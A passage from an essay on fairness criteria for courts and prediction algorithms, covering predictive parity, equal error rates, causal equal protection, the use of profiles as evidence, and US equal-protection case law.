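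The committee approves 194 men, of whom 162 (84%) are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 (27%) are qualified. Its error rates are the same for men and women, but its approval is much weaker evidence that a woman is qualified. Researchers who sent the committee identical applications under male and female names would find no discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree with them, and he sees no reason to judge a court or an algorithm differently.

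To support this, he considers a committee that gives every man five extra points. The men it approves might still be more likely to be qualified than the women it approves. If unequal predictive value were unfair to men, then men could complain of bias even though the committee favoured them.

He also argues that Long's reasoning would rule out complaints about unequal predictive value. Suppose a larger share of approved women than of approved men are unqualified. An unqualified man would still have had the same 10% chance of mistaken approval if he had been a woman with the same abilities. He therefore has no reason to prefer being in the other group and, by Long's reasoning, no grounds for complaint.

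This is a good argument against requiring predictive parity, but it does not show that fairness requires equal error rates instead. A committee could pass the test with identical applications and still have unequal error rates, just as a language model could pass a swap test and still have them. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that fairness requires neither predictive parity nor equal error rates. He allows for adjusting risk scores to equalise errors, but does not argue that courts should do so once crime prevention and legitimacy are also considered.

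Fleisher generalizes this intermediate position in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, treating the criteria as evidence about fairness rather than as necessary or sufficient conditions for it. Hedden allows for something similar. On this view, a gap in error rates can justify an investigation without justifying a change in the threshold. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) instead propose Spanning in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, a criterion weaker than calibration that can hold together with equal error rates outside trivial cases. This removes the dilemma only for someone who thinks fairness requires no more than Spanning.

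### Causal equal protection

Di Bello and colleagues try to keep what is right in the equal error rates rule while avoiding the counterexamples. The right that Di Bello defended with O'Neil now seems too broad to them. If a burglar leaves a size 10 footprint, the only innocent people it puts at risk of conviction are those with size 10 feet, but using the footprint is not unfair. Their narrower principle, causal equal protection, covers only socially important traits such as race, sex and class, and the test is whether such a trait causes a higher risk of error.

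Let *C* = 1 stand for a conviction and *Y* = 0 for innocence, and let *A* be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The ordinary rule for wrongful convictions compares the rates among innocent men and innocent women:

P(*C* = 1 | *A* = 1 and *Y* = 0) = P(*C* = 1 | *A* = 0 and *Y* = 0).

Causal equal protection replaces these observed rates with the results of imagined interventions:

P(*C* = 1 | do[*A* = 1] and do[*Y* = 0]) = P(*C* = 1 | do[*A* = 0] and do[*Y* = 0]).

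The term do[*A* = 1] means setting a person's sex to male in a causal model and letting the change affect everything that sex influences. The term do[*Y* = 0] holds the person innocent, which removes any effect of sex that works through the crime itself. If men commit more burglaries and therefore leave more fingerprints, a court does not violate the principle by convicting more men on fingerprint evidence.

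The formula explains the counterexamples. Moving a person to another room or discussion section would not change their score or grade, and changing a defendant's religion would not change his age. The principle also reveals bias that equal error rates can hide, for example when prosecutors bring weak cases against the group that a jury disfavours.

Much of the argument depends on the difference between traits that predict crime and evidence that a crime produces. Poverty or childhood exposure to violence may predict crime, and race may influence both through discrimination. If a court counts these traits as evidence, race affects the verdict even for innocent people. A footprint or a witness's memory, by contrast, normally exists because of the crime. A court may therefore consider a defendant's sex when a witness reports seeing a man. Being male then counts against the defendant only because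 it matches evidence from this crime, just as being female would if the witness had reported a woman. But the court may not reason that the defendant is probably guilty because men commit more crimes.

Evidence that a crime produces can still be biased. Di Bello and colleagues imagine witnesses who tell the truth but testify only against Black people. They also consider segregation that causes Black people to live nearer to high-crime areas, where witnesses see them more often. In the second case they would still allow eyewitness evidence, but would give it less weight against Black defendants to balance the effect of segregation. Fairness can thus require a court to take race into account. As in the identification example above, weighing the testimony correctly may not achieve that balance, so the court would have to aim for equal risks directly.

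Causal equal protection distinguishes between the two versions of the example court that have identical error rates. A court that uses sex itself as a reason to convict violates the principle, and a single evidence threshold would satisfy it. If the court relies instead on *z*, the number in its records that tends to be higher for men, a single threshold violates the principle when being male causes the higher values, for instance because police record more of men's minor offences. The court would then need a higher threshold for men than for women. If the difference is only a correlation, as with age and religion, the single threshold is fair.

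A swap test would miss an effect that works through *z*, because the number in the case file would stay the same. Applying the principle requires knowing how sex affects arrests, records and testimony, which statistics on verdicts do not show. Some philosophers also doubt that sex or race is something one can change in a single person while leaving the rest of society as it is. Di Bello and colleagues sketch a version that changes the strength of the causal connections instead, but leave the details for later work.

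### Profiles and the particular crime

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, reject the assumption both sides have made so far, that a profile makes guilt more likely. A criminal record may be evidence that a person commits burglaries at some time, but a trial concerns one burglary at a particular time and place.

Di Bello and colleagues illustrate the gap with four equally common types of burglary. In wealthy areas, 40% of daytime burglars and 70% of night-time burglars have earlier convictions. In low-income areas, the figures are 90% and 95%. The average is 74%, which is far too high for a daytime burglary in a wealthy area. Courts rarely know the figure for crimes exactly like the one on trial. Di Bello and colleagues therefore conclude that the value of the profile is unknown, much as jurors cannot judge an eyewitness identification if they know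 nothing about the light or the distance.

Their own figures suggest a weaker conclusion. If 1% of the population has a record, as they suppose elsewhere in the article, a record multiplies the odds of guilt by about 40 for the first type of burglary and about 95 for the last. Jurors who did not know the type would still know that a record pointed towards guilt, though not how strongly. The argument is stronger for a weak profile, which could point towards guilt in one type of case and away from it in another.

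Sex may be such a profile, and counting it may make a court more accurate overall but less accurate in a particular type of case. In the worked court, counting sex prevented about 25 wrong verdicts in 2,000. The base rate used there is the share of men on trial who committed the crime they are charged with, so it does not confuse one crime with crime in general, but it is an average over many types of case. Suppose that 65% of defendants in fraud cases are guilty, whether they are men or women. The best threshold is then 0.69 for both sexes, and 85.2% of verdicts are correct. If the court kept the thresholds based on all its cases, 0.31 for men and 1.00 for women, it would get only 84.0% right in fraud trials with equal numbers of each sex.

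The distinction may also explain why people object less to the use of profiles in bail decisions. A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether the defendant will commit any crime, so general tendencies are directly relevant.

### Unequal conditions behind unequal predictions

The legal scholar Sandra Mayson holds that "race neutrality is not attainable" and compares prediction to a mirror. If past conditions were unequal, any accurate prediction, whether by a judge or a computer, will reflect the inequality. On this view, adjusting the prediction does not change the underlying inequality.

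Hedden reaches a similar practical conclusion by comparing predictions with a charge for driving in a crowded city. The charge may burden poor drivers more, but a better solution than abolishing it could be to cut taxes for people on low incomes. Similarly, a government could keep an accurate prediction and change how officials act on it, or spend money on the conditions that lead to crime. Hedden admits that these alternatives may be politically impossible, and that a company selling a risk tool cannot adopt them. Changing the prediction may then be the best option left, though he would not call the original prediction unfair. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, likewise separates the fairness of a procedure from the justice of the resulting distribution.

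The mirror comparison fits a risk score, which gives a probability, better than it fits a verdict. A court that convicts a defendant declares that he committed a particular act, which is false if he is innocent. Unequal conditions may explain why more men than women commit crimes, but they do not justify convicting an innocent man on weaker evidence.

### Separate thresholds and equal treatment in law

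Di Bello and O'Neil note that courts in practice apply one standard of proof to everyone. This does not settle what equal treatment requires, because the standard can refer to the evidence or to the probability of guilt. In the worked example, requiring a 90% probability of guilt for everyone means that the court needs less evidence to convict a man than a woman. The uniform evidence threshold that equalises error rates instead allows the court to convict women at a lower probability of guilt than men.

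American courts have reasons to prefer equal treatment of the evidence. The court that reversed the Vue convictions objected that the prosecution had invited jurors to put the brothers' "racial and cultural background into the balance". Governments have somewhat more legal room to distinguish by sex than by race, but an accurate statistic is not always enough to justify doing so. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. The state had shown that police arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women. The court held that a distinction by sex must serve an important purpose and be substantially related to it, and found this correlation too weak.

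A lower evidence threshold for men would presumably have to pass the same test. Its supporters could cite the gain in accuracy, as the Wisconsin court did in *Loomis*, but that ruling concerned sentencing. Using men's higher base rate to decide whether a man committed the crime would be much closer to what the appeals court rejected in the Vue case.

Separate thresholds could also serve the opposite purpose. In the version of the worked court with *z*, equal error rates require more evidence against men than against women. Supporters would have to justify this open difference in treatment as a way to equalise the risk to innocent people, and a woman convicted on evidence too weak to convict a man would have an obvious ground for appeal. Causal equal protection would support the separate thresholds if being male caused the higher values of *z*. But it is a moral principle, and Di Bello and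 O'Neil likewise take no position on what the constitution requires.

A court can reduce some unequal risks of mistaken conviction while applying the same standard of proof to every defendant. One review of experiments found that white witnesses are 56% more likely than Black witnesses to misidentify an innocent Black suspect. In 2011 the Supreme Court of New Jersey required judges to tell jurors about sources of error in eyewitness evidence. Such instructions let jurors discount an unreliable identification.
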